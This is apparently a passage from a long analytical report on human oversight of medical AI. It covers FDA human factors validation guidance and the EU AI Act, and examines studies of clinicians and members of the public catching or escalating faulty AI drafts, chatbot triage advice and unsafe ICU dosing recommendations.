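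The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each group of users. Nurses and doctors who handle the same inbox would count as two groups if they do different tasks, or if their knowledge differs in ways that affect how they use the product, so the manufacturer would need at least 30 people. The FDA bases the number on a 2003 experiment by Faulkner, in which 60 people with varying experience used the same software. Samples of 15 people found 97% of the known problems on average, and never less than 90%. Samples of five found 86% on average, but one found only 55%. A test with 15 people is therefore suited to discovering problems, mainly common ones. A problem that affects one user in 20 has only about a 54% chance of appearing at least once among 15 people.

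After the tasks, the tester interviews each participant about every error and every close call, meaning an error the participant corrected in time. The questions should be open and neutral, such as "How did that happen?" In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, three participants start flushing an infusion line before disconnecting it from the patient, and the observers can't tell why. In the interviews, the three say the options on the screen confused them, and two others who made no error say the same. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and tests again, and the errors disappear.

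Some errors have less to do with the screen. In another example, several users of a blood glucose meter skip the disinfectant wipe, though they have read the warning and know the risk of infection. "That's just not how I do it," they explain. The FDA would accept the remaining risk because a redesign would probably not help and the meter's benefits outweigh the harm. A nurse who admits that she never bothers the on-call doctor at night would be giving much the same answer, but the risk would be harder to accept if a patient could die.

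The FDA sets no pass mark. Testers record use errors, but they don't estimate how often each one happens or compare the total with a numerical limit. In a successful test, users make no errors that could cause serious harm and that a better design could prevent or reduce. If such errors persist, the manufacturer has to show that reducing them further isn't practical and that the device's benefits outweigh the risk. A promise to add a warning or more training isn't enough unless new test data show that this works.

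The FDA revised the guidance on 3 August 2026. According to Research Collective, a human factors company, the agency updated definitions, shortened the section on documentation and removed a sample report. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) found no fundamental change in what the agency expects of a validation test, and says the new definitions follow IEC 62366-1 more closely.

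### Writing "this needs review" as a critical task

Suppose nurses at a clinic use an AI to draft replies to patients' messages, and the nurses can forward any message to the doctor on call. A parent writes that a child is vomiting, very thirsty and unusually tired. These can be signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. The AI drafts friendly advice about stomach bugs.

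*Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, by Fiala and Maiorana of the FDA (2026), lists the columns of the risk analysis table that the agency now recommends. An entry for the nurse's decision might look like this.

| Column | Entry for the nurse's decision |
|---|---|
| Task | Recognise that a draft reply needs a doctor's review, and forward it before anything goes to the patient |
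| Possible use errors | Sends the draft; improves the wording but keeps the wrong advice; forwards it only after replying |
| Hazardous situation | A child in ketoacidosis stays at home on advice meant for a stomach bug |
| Potential harm | Late treatment, coma, death |
| Severity | Highest level on the manufacturer's scale |
| Critical task? | Yes |
| Risk controls | Patient's message beside the draft; alert for urgent symptoms; one-click forwarding to the doctor on call |
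| Validation method | Simulated inbox containing sound and faulty drafts |

The first entry has to describe something an observer can see and score, such as forwarding the message before replying, rather than "uses clinical judgement". The risk controls need testing too, because an alert can create a new problem. In a hypothetical example from the 2016 guidance, a user ignores a genuine warning that a device is overheating because they have seen too many false ones. Users would probably also ignore an alert that fired on every mention of vomiting.

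Suppose the manufacturer tests the product with 18 drafts that are all correct. A nurse who reads each draft against the patient's message and a nurse who clicks "send" 18 times without reading anything would both get a perfect score. The critical task never came up, because no draft needed review, so the test would not meet the FDA's condition that participants perform every critical task. The FDA also advises including rare situations in which an error could cause serious harm, so the manufacturer can't justify leaving out drafts that need review because the AI is usually right.

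The unit of analysis in IEC 62366-1 is the use scenario, which covers the user's tasks, the setting and the device's responses. ISPE, a pharmaceutical engineering association, highlights the standard's term for scenarios that could lead to harm, "hazard-related use scenario". Under the standard's definition of a use scenario, reviewing a sound draft and reviewing a dangerous one are different scenarios, even though the nurse sees the same screen and buttons.

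Participants may miss faulty output because they don't expect a test to include it. The FDA's guidance describes a similar case, in which a hypothetical user fails to check a component's expiry date because he didn't expect expired parts in a test. The FDA allows the manufacturer to classify this as a "test artifact", an error caused by the artificial situation, and to leave the design alone. A nurse who missed the ketoacidosis could similarly say she assumed the company would show her its best drafts, and sometimes this would be true. But a manufacturer could explain away almost every missed fault like this, and the FDA warns that a test with many artifacts may need repeating under more realistic conditions. It would help to tell participants beforehand what real users would know, such as that the AI sometimes makes serious mistakes, without saying that this batch contains any.

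The test also needs someone to escalate to. The FDA doesn't discuss this, but its advice on telephone help lines is easy to apply here. If users would have a help line in real life, the test may include one, but the person answering should not sit in the room or guide participants through the tasks. A tester could play the clinic's on-call doctor by phone, sounding busy and answering only what the nurse asks. If the doctor sat beside her with nothing to do, asking for help would be easier than on a real night shift.

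If a nurse has no reason to call anyone during the simulation, observers can't tell whether the nurse knows whom to call. The FDA recommends testing such knowledge afterwards with open, neutral questions. It discourages timing tasks unless speed matters clinically. Speed does matter here, so the manufacturer would have to set a time limit in advance.

### What the rules for AI add

Since 1 August 2026, another FDA guidance document has helped manufacturers decide how much of this work to submit. Fiala and Maiorana describe three categories. In the least demanding, the manufacturer submits only a conclusion and a short summary. In the second, it also explains why it is leaving out validation data. In the third, it must submit a full report with a validation test, typically because the device has critical tasks and a complex interface or a history of use errors.

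One of their examples for the lightest category is software that helps doctors find lesions in the gut. The manufacturer improves the detection algorithm but keeps the interface, users and training the same, so it doesn't have to submit new human factors test data. This makes sense if users only have to operate the screen, but less sense if they also have to notice when the software is wrong. A new algorithm may make different mistakes, and one that makes fewer may lead people to check less, as steady automation did in the flight simulations of Parasuraman and colleagues. At the FDA's town hall on the guidance (2026), Fiala stressed that the categories govern what a manufacturer submits, not what it should test. The manufacturer therefore has to recognize for itself that a new test may be needed even when the screen hasn't changed.

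The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a January 2025 draft marked "not for implementation", deals with AI directly. According to Henry and Forton (2026), human factors specialists at Emergo by UL, it gives fairly detailed recommendations on managing use-related risks, designing the interface and validating it with users. The label should tell users that the device contains AI, what its inputs and outputs are, how well it performs, and all its known limitations, according to a summary by the law firm King & Spalding, *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*.

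Knowing a tool's limitations helps users decide when to escalate, because they know which outputs to doubt. If the drafting tool often misses emergencies in children, its label should include this, and the tester can ask the nurses afterwards whether they remember it. A nurse could remember the limitation and still miss a sick child an hour later, so the label doesn't replace testing with the simulated inbox.

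The FDA had not finalised this draft by spring 2026, but MedTech Dive reported in April that the head of the agency's device centre still planned to. In October, Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that AI was among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA (2026) also asked for views on how to assess the risks of devices built on generative AI, the kind that writes free text, and how to evaluate the devices before and after release.

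In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include AI in many medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act names. Awareness is a modest goal, since Skitka's participants knew the aid could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

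Article 14's general list doesn't include asking another person. The closest provision is a special rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The review is compulsory, so it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem.

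The Act became law in 2024. As first adopted, it applies these duties from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to December 2027 at the latest, and the second to August 2028 at the latest. A manufacturer should check which dates are in force.

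Neither the FDA's guidance nor Article 14 of the AI Act requires anyone to measure how often users catch a system's faults. The FDA's validation test is deliberately not designed to measure rates, and its AI document is only a draft of non-binding advice. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare their systems' accuracy, but Article 14 sets no figure for how many faults a human overseer should catch and prescribes no test to measure it. An FDA-style validation test would at least expose a fault that most users miss, provided the manufacturer had included that fault in the test.

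### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

Many patients in the United States can write to their doctors through a secure website, or patient portal, and doctors increasingly use AI to draft the replies. In 2025, Biro and colleagues published a simulation in *npj Digital Medicine* that tested whether doctors notice errors in those drafts. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, the researchers asked 20 practising primary care doctors around Baltimore and Washington to review and edit 18 AI-generated replies to common kinds of message. Four of the drafts had planted errors.

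One draft misspelt the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis to a stomach bug, as in the clinic example.

For each of the four faulty drafts, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the error, and 15 missed it in the case of the child with ketoacidosis. Overall, the doctors missed about two-thirds of their 80 chances to catch an error. Only one doctor corrected all four drafts, and the other 19 each "sent" at least one reply with an error.

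Between seven and nine doctors sent each faulty draft without changing a word. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four must have edited each draft and still left the error in, and at least six must have done so in the ketoacidosis case. Counting edits in software logs could therefore overstate oversight, because some doctors edited a message and left it dangerously wrong.

In surveys after the task, 19 of the 20 doctors called the drafts helpful, 18 trusted the AI's performance, 16 agreed that it reduced their mental workload and 15 believed the drafts were safe to use. At least 14 of those 15 had let an error through during the task. A company that relied on the survey would have concluded that its product was ready. The FDA warns in its guidance that a user can make several errors, notice none of them and have no complaints in the interview. It therefore advises testers to judge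 critical tasks by watching people do them.

The simulation does several things a validation test should. It used practising doctors rather than students or volunteers from the internet, and more of them than the FDA's minimum of 15. It mixed sound drafts with faulty ones, and two of the faults could plainly kill someone. A manufacturer who got these results would have to revise the design. The sample is small but big enough to support that conclusion. Five of the 20 doctors caught the ketoacidosis, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 49% for the true share, so even at the top of that range about half of such doctors would miss it.

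The causes are less clear. The researchers suggest automation bias, confirmation bias, failure to consider other diagnoses once the AI's answer seems plausible, and exhaustion from overwork. They also suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most drafts were fine. All are plausible, but they call for different remedies. If doctors read only the draft and skimmed the patient's message, a new layout might help, but if they read both and found the stomach bug convincing, it probably wouldn't. Asking each doctor about each missed error, as the FDA recommends, would help separate these explanations. Researchers could also test the idea about vigilance by varying the order of the drafts and checking whether doctors miss more errors late in the session.

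The figures for the four faulty drafts also aren't enough to measure how well the doctors told good drafts from bad. That would require knowing how often they needlessly changed the substance of the 14 sound drafts.

The test also didn't measure escalation, because the doctors succeeded by correcting the draft themselves. That is usually the right response for a doctor who spots a misspelt medicine, but a nurse reviewing the draft about the possible blood clot might need to call someone. Nurses and pharmacists answer patient messages too, and a test of a product meant for them would need at least 15 participants from each group. It would also need to give them a colleague they could reach, as fuller simulations of hospital work do.

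The simulation probably had a higher share of faulty drafts than doctors would meet at work. Four of the 18 drafts (22%) were faulty, and two (11%) were plainly life-threatening. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 100 invented messages from cancer patients in which about 7% of the AI's drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death. That study used GPT-4, released in 2023, and newer models presumably do better. If people become less watchful as faults get rarer, doctors may catch a smaller share of faults in real work than they did in the simulation.

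However, doctors at work can ignore the draft and write their own reply, and they often do. In the live trials that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians used between 12% and 36% of the drafts. In one trial, they used only 2.6% with little or no editing, whereas in the simulation 35% to 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Fewer faulty drafts would therefore reach patients than the simulation suggests, if clinicians are at least as likely to discard a faulty draft as a sound one. That is doubtful for a reply like the one about the stomach bug, which reads well and is wrong only given what the parent wrote.

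## Members of the public deciding whether to see a doctor

Unlike the doctors in the patient-portal simulation, who could correct a bad draft themselves, a parent at home who asks a chatbot about a vomiting child usually can't correct a bad answer and has no supervisor to ask. For the parent, escalating means seeking human care, such as by calling a doctor or an ambulance. A sick child may need a doctor even if everything the chatbot wrote was true, so the reference standard here is the level of care the symptoms require.

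### A trial with ten medical scenarios

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this decision in a randomised trial of 1,298 UK adults. Participants read scenarios that described the symptoms as their own. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The scenarios also included lifestyle and medical history, some of it irrelevant, so participants had to work out which details mattered. They then chose one of five levels of care (self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, accident and emergency, or an ambulance) and named the conditions they had in mind.

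Three doctors revised the ten scenarios until they agreed on the best level of care for each. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions that each scenario suggested. Participants got credit for naming any condition on the combined list. Requiring the first three doctors to agree produced a clear standard but excluded borderline cases, where people presumably most want advice.

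The researchers randomly assigned 340 people to GPT-4o, 343 to Llama 3, 314 to Command R+ and 301 to a control group. Each person answered one or two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group. People in the chatbot groups had to send at least one message per scenario. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the full scenarios and the same questions directly to the chatbots.

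| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using each chatbot | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Controls | More often than chatbot users | About as often as chatbot users |

Across all four groups, people chose the right level 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. With 600 responses per group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is nearly six percentage points, or slightly more given that many people answered twice. The trial could therefore have missed a small effect of the chatbots on this decision, good or bad. The result for naming conditions is much clearer, since the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of chatbot users. On their project page, Bean and colleagues conclude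 that people are better off using online searches or their own judgement. The trial supports this for working out what might be wrong, but not for deciding how urgently to seek care.

The chatbots were also much worse at choosing a level of care than at naming conditions. Someone who gave GPT-4o the whole scenario and followed its answer would still have chosen the wrong level about a third of the time.

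### Too little care and too much

People in all four groups who chose wrongly tended to choose too little care. People using GPT-4o and Llama 3 chose slightly more urgent care than controls, but the difference could be due to chance. The accuracy score counts all errors equally. A student with bleeding around the brain who books a routine appointment may die before it, but that error counts the same as going to accident and emergency when an ambulance would have been better.

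The direction of the errors also depends on the scenarios, because nobody can choose too little care for a cold that needs none, or too much for an emergency that needs an ambulance. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a milder set of cases and separated the results by urgency. They asked 600 people in Germany to each read one of 27 descriptions that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care, then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and chose again. The reported percentages correspond to these numbers of people who chose correctly.

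| Care that the case called for | Before and after ChatGPT's advice | Before and after Ada's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 15, then 20 of 22 | 14, then 18 of 22 |
| A doctor, but not an emergency | 129, then 132 of 154 | 130, then 131 of 157 |
| Self-care | 20, then 10 of 123 | 16, then 45 of 122 |
| All cases | 164, then 162 of 299 | 160, then 194 of 301 |

Before they saw any advice, most people seem to have chosen to see a doctor almost regardless of the symptoms. This habit leads to too much care when most cases are mild and too little when many are serious, so the two trials may not conflict.

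Everyone who got a self-care case wrong was seeking care they didn't need, so the self-care row also gives the false-escalation rate. It rose from 84% to 92% with ChatGPT and fell from 87% to 63% with Ada. ChatGPT's overall accuracy barely changed because the losses in self-care cases offset the gains elsewhere. In signal detection terms, ChatGPT seems mainly to have lowered people's criterion for seeking care, while Ada helped them tell mild cases from serious ones. The evidence on emergencies is limited because each group had only 22 people, and neither improvement there was statistically significant.

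Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 people while they used the tools. One had been fairly sure the symptoms weren't urgent, but became confused when ChatGPT listed the worst diagnoses first. Others who couldn't reconcile the advice with their own view decided to see a doctor quickly. Chatbots also readily recommend seeing a doctor. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* put 227 real patients' questions to four chatbots and rated how strongly each reply recommended professional help. According to the study's *Multimedia Appendix*, the advice became stronger as urgency increased, but even for the least urgent questions, every chatbot's median reply explicitly told the patient to consult a professional.

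Kopka and colleagues conclude that people often ignored wrong advice, but the counts behind this conclusion are inconsistent. They list 170 people in the Ada group who were wrong at first and then got correct advice, although only 141 people in that group were wrong at first. Participants in this trial also saw an answer that ChatGPT had already written from the full description, so they could not leave out any details.

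### What people typed and what they took away

In the Oxford trial, people had to describe the symptoms themselves. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 66% of conversations, Llama 3 in 67% and Command R+ in 73%, all well below their scores when given the whole scenario. People named a relevant condition in their final answers only about half as often. Much of the chatbots' knowledge was therefore lost because they often didn't get the information they needed, and because people often didn't use the right suggestion when they got one.

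Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen conversations, one for each combination of chatbot and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition, and in seven of those 16 the user added symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked about.

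People with real symptoms also leave things out. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) analysed a large collection of real health conversations with chatbots and found that users often omitted context without meaning to. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), 7 of 15 participants were unsure of details of their own health or could not recall them clearly, especially the timing and frequency of symptoms. Some added a forgotten detail later and asked whether it changed the advice.

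Small differences in wording could change the advice a chatbot gave. Two people in the Oxford trial told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, all signs of bleeding around the brain. Only one mentioned that the headache had started suddenly. GPT-4o advised one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Chatbots made other kinds of mistakes too. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which weren't central to the scenario, and another recommended Australia's emergency number.

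When the chatbots did suggest something useful, people had trouble recognising it. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 39% were relevant, so they did little better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. Two people seemed to judge the chatbot's advice as they would a person's, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". But some users coped well. In a scenario about kidney stone pain, one user guided Llama 3 to the right answer after it initially misread the symptoms.

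Advice can also be hard to follow when it recommends several things at once. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for medical chatbots, gives the example of a reply about dizziness that combines self-care tips, a warning about when to get urgent help and a request for more information. A reader could interpret such a reply as recommending almost any level of care. Under the benchmark's standard for this case, the chatbot should ask for the missing information and include brief safety precautions.

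Most of this analysis concerns naming conditions, but people can escalate without naming one. The student at the cinema can go to hospital without knowing what causes such headaches. To test escalation, it would be more useful to record the level of care the chatbot advised in each conversation and compare it with the level the person chose. This would separate people who followed bad advice from people who ignored good advice. Bean and colleagues have published their data, so another group could do this without running a new trial.

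People who used GPT-4o chose the right level of care no more often than controls and named fewer relevant conditions, but after the task they were more willing than controls to recommend chatbots for medical purposes. The doctors who reviewed draft replies were also satisfied with an AI whose errors they had missed.

### Why simulated patients did not predict the result

Recruiting people is slow, so developers often test chatbots on simulated patients, which are language models. Bean and colleagues checked whether simulated patients could have replaced their human participants. They gave GPT-4o each scenario and instructed it to play a patient without medical knowledge, use lay language, keep its messages short and invent no symptoms. It then consulted one of the three chatbots and answered the same questions as the human participants. The researchers ran each combination of scenario and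 chatbot ten times, for 300 conversations.

The simulated patients chose the right level of care 57% of the time and named a relevant condition 61% of the time. The chatbots alone had averaged 56% and 95%. The simulation therefore reproduced roughly half the drop in naming conditions but showed no drop in choosing care.

Simulated patients' results also didn't predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. If simulated patients using GPT-4o did 30 percentage points better on one scenario than on another, real people did only about 10 points better on average. The link was about as weak for Llama 3 and weaker for Command R+. For naming conditions, there was no link.

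One reason is that the simulated patients behaved too consistently. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten runs chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. Real people given the same scenario and chatbot varied much more. A language model told to act as if it had no medical knowledge still has that knowledge, so it may mention the symptoms that matter or recognise the right suggestion in a list. Bean and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the high scores.

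Newer simulators are designed to be more lifelike. *SIM-UT* (2026) uses personas based on real groups of users, who may type misspelt one-word answers or change the subject, and recommends such tests as standard practice for triage chatbots. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) checked whether its simulated patients stuck to the facts. An AI judge rated 96.6% of the 8,210 medical details they gave as accurate to their profiles. But a patient can be accurate about everything they say and still forget to mention that the headache came on suddenly. To show that a simulator can replace people in these tests, its developers would have to show that it leaves out the same things people do and then makes similar decisions.

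Simulated patients are still useful for finding faults cheaply. If a chatbot tells a simulated patient with a dangerous headache to lie down, its developer has found a problem to fix. But if the chatbot gives good advice to every simulated patient, the developer doesn't know how many real people would go to hospital.

### Invented symptoms and nothing at stake

Nobody in the Oxford trial was ill, which is its most obvious weakness. Participants earned £2.25 whether or not they chose well, and some may have typed the minimum. Someone in severe pain would probably try harder to describe it. But participants also had a clear written list of symptoms, which real patients have to notice and remember for themselves. The 43% accuracy could therefore be lower or higher than it would be in real life.

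Fear and cost also affect the decision. A frightened parent may go to hospital after reading a reassuring answer, and someone who can't afford a doctor or a day off work may stay at home after reading an alarming one. In the trial, calling an ambulance took one click. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fairer because they all faced the same artificial conditions, but chatbots might still help more, or less, when people are worried about their own health. Carelessness alone doesn't explain the results, because the control group earned the same fee and still named more relevant conditions.

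Studies of real patients avoid some of these problems. Cheng (2026), in *2 Minute Medicine*, summarises research by Cotte and colleagues on the care patients intended to seek and the care they actually received after using an AI symptom checker. The patients became less uncertain and used healthcare more appropriately. But to count missed escalations, researchers would also need a doctor to assess the people who stayed at home.

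### Newer chatbots

The third objection is that the models are old. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and GPT-4o is now several generations behind. They expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether real users would benefit.

Several tests from 2026 examine newer chatbots without real users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used written cases to test ChatGPT Health, a feature OpenAI launched in January that advises people how urgently to see a clinician. According to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), the feature recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead of a visit to the emergency department in more than half of emergencies. In borderline cases, its advice shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the patient reported that family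 or friends had played down the symptoms.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) traces the figure for emergencies to 33 of 64 responses, all to variants of four written cases, two about worsening asthma and two about diabetic ketoacidosis. The test is therefore good evidence of a problem with these two emergencies, but weak evidence of how often the product misses others.

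*PersonaChatBench* (2026) suggests that a newer model can still depend on what users choose to tell it. In one example, a simulated patient who is private and short of time asks GPT-6 Sol to stay focused. The model does so, but never learns some of the patient's medical history. In a matched conversation, a more forthcoming patient volunteers more information, and the model uses it. Two illustrative conversations with simulated patients can't show how often this happens with real people, but the problem resembles the one in the Oxford transcripts.

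Two large experiments from 2026 did involve real people, but they were already planning to see a doctor. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a basic chatbot with two versions designed to help people prepare for an appointment. Researchers offered the study to 5,960 American adults through the Google Health app. People who used the specialised versions were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a hospital in China's Sichuan province gave randomly selected patients access to a chatbot as they booked their appointments. Neither experiment can show whether newer chatbots help people decide to seek care.

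It is therefore still unknown whether better models have narrowed the gap that Bean and colleagues found. Repeating their trial with a current chatbot would test this directly, and the scenarios and code are public. Participants' fees for the original trial came to only about £2,900. A new trial with 600 responses per group would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting an eight-percentage-point improvement in how often people choose the right level of care, or a slightly lower chance if many people answered twice.

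## Intensive care doctors who could ask a senior colleague

For *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care doctors in a mock hospital ward. They showed the doctors AI advice that was sometimes dangerous and asked, for each patient, whether they wanted help from a senior doctor. This was closer to how escalation happens at work than the patient-portal simulation, where doctors had no colleague to turn to, or the Oxford trial, where participants sought human care by clicking on an option.

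### A ward round in a simulation suite

The ward was a room in Imperial College London's simulation centre. It had a mannequin that doctors could examine, a monitor showing vital signs, a paper chart with observations and blood results, and a note on the patient's history. A researcher played the bedside nurse and could give only standardised answers.

Doctors already do much of their training in rooms like this. Physical simulation is more realistic than a written scenario, though less so than a real ward. The patients are invented, but the doctor still has to walk round the bed, find the relevant facts and deal with another person. Samples tend to be small because every participant has to come to the room, in this case for about an hour.

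All the patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that can make blood pressure collapse. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too much or too little of either can be fatal, but nobody knows the best dose for a particular patient. Doctors in the experiment who saw the same case prescribed very different amounts.

Each doctor saw six patients. After examining a patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and said whether they would like a senior doctor's support. Senior doctors could ask for a second opinion instead. An AI recommendation then appeared on a large screen with four kinds of explanation. The doctor rated how far they agreed with it and answered the questions about doses, confidence and help again. Finally, the doctor said whether they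 would stop the AI's treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically. The researchers added this question because a doctor can disagree with a dose without thinking it dangerous.

The AI was fictitious, and the researchers wrote its recommendations. Each doctor got four safe ones and two unsafe ones, which were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a dramatic increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) report in a companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, that when the team tried out the cases on other critical care doctors, 93% of their ratings matched the intended labels of safe and unsafe. The first patient always came with safe advice, so that doctors would start with some trust in the system. The researchers told the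 doctors that the AI had done well on past patients' records and that nobody had yet tested it on new patients.

### Why 92% is too generous

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones (44 of 152). The second figure need not be alarming, because stopping a safe recommendation is not always a mistake. When doctors disagree this much about doses, some will object to one that others find reasonable. The patient then gets the doctor's own prescription, which may be just as good.

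Doctors who rejected the AI's advice may still have been influenced by it. In 105 of the 228 cases, they changed at least one of their doses after seeing the advice. Vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The unsafe doses were much further from what doctors had planned, so doctors could move further toward them.

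The paper's abstract reports a more flattering result, with 92% of clinicians rejecting unsafe recommendations and 29% rejecting safe ones. The 92% counts as rejections seven cases in which the doctor would have let the unsafe treatment run but asked for senior help. Festor and colleagues assume the senior would most likely have stopped it. No senior took part in these decisions, so the experiment can't test that assumption.

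The comparison is also unfair, because the 92% includes requests for help and the 29% doesn't. A fair comparison would use the share of safe recommendations that doctors either stopped or asked about, which the paper doesn't report. That share must be at least 36%, the share they asked about, and could be as high as 65% if no doctor did both for the same patient.

### Most requests had little to do with the AI

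Before seeing any advice, doctors wanted senior help with 40% of the patients. This rose to 57% after unsafe advice and fell to 36% after safe advice, though the fall was small enough to be due to chance. Unsafe advice therefore prompted some doctors to ask for help. But if they had already wanted help with 40% of the 76 patients for whom the advice was unsafe, they would have made about 30 of the 43 requests anyway, and the advice would have prompted about 13.

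The formula for *d'* shows how well each response separated unsafe advice from safe advice.

| Doctor's response after the advice | Unsafe advice (76) | Safe advice (152) | *d'* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would stop the AI's treatment | 83% | 29% | 1.5 |
| Asked for senior help | 57% | 36% | 0.5 |
| Either or both | 92% | Between 36% and 65% | Between 1.0 and 1.8 |

Suppose an observer had to guess which of two recommendations was unsafe, knowing only how strongly a doctor was inclined to stop each one. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, a *d'* of 1.5 means the observer would be right about 86% of the time. The observer would be right about 65% of the time if they knew only how strongly the doctor was inclined to ask for help, compared with 50% by chance. The approximate 95% confidence intervals for *d'* (1.1 to 1.9 for stopping and 0.2 to 0.9 for asking) don't overlap.

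This doesn't mean that the doctors were bad at asking for help, because the question about stopping concerned the AI's dose, while the question about help concerned the doctor's own decision. A doctor who sees an absurd dose can confidently reject it without needing a colleague. With another patient, the same doctor may see nothing wrong with the AI's advice but still want help because the patient is very ill and the right dose is unclear. Averaging over doctors who differ widely in how readily they ask also lowers *d'* somewhat. Still, a hospital would get a poor estimate of how well its doctors catch AI errors by counting their requests for help.

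A second table, which follows from the published percentages, shows how stopping and asking overlapped for the 76 unsafe recommendations.

| | Asked for help | Did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop the treatment (63) | 36 | 27 |
| Would let it run (13) | 7 | 6 |

Doctors asked for help with 57% of the unsafe recommendations they would have stopped and 54% of those they would have let run. Requests covered about half of the misses mainly because doctors asked about half of these patients whether or not they saw the danger. Thirteen misses are too few to show whether doctors who miss the danger ask more or less often. There is some evidence that they ask more often: in plots of the doses that doctors chose, Festor and colleagues found that the doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion. That would make asking a better safeguard than the table suggests.

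The seven requests in the bottom row protect a patient only if the senior gets the decision right. Senior doctors in the experiment stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations themselves. If seniors had done as well on those seven cases and changed no other decisions, the total would have been about 91%, close to the published figure. But a senior who takes over a case can also overrule a junior who was right. If the senior's decision had replaced the first doctor's in all 43 cases where someone asked, the total would have been about 82%, no better than when doctors had nobody to ask.

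Senior doctors may do worse when the AI's mistake is less obvious. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones, so experience only partly protected them. A senior who hears about the patient but not the AI's advice might avoid this influence, which is one more reason to record what people say when they escalate.

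### Juniors asked more than twice as often

Doctors with less than five years' experience in intensive care asked for help with 70% of patients, and those with more experience asked for help with 28%. Festor and colleagues don't say whether these figures cover requests made before the advice, after it, or at either point. It seems most likely that they cover requests at either point, because the average of the two figures is higher than the overall share of requests at each stage on its own.

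Juniors stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations and seniors stopped 83%. The published overall rate is also 83%, which is impossible with these two rates, so one of the figures must be slightly off. If requests for help are counted too, the rates rise to 94% for juniors and 91% for seniors. Both differences between the groups could be due to chance. Still, it makes sense that people who are less able to judge a dose alone can be about as safe if they ask for help more often, provided that someone competent answers.

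The paper doesn't break down each group's requests by whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so we can't tell whether juniors were better at choosing when to ask or simply had a lower threshold for asking. The seniors weren't necessarily overconfident either, since a consultant has less to gain than a trainee from asking a consultant.

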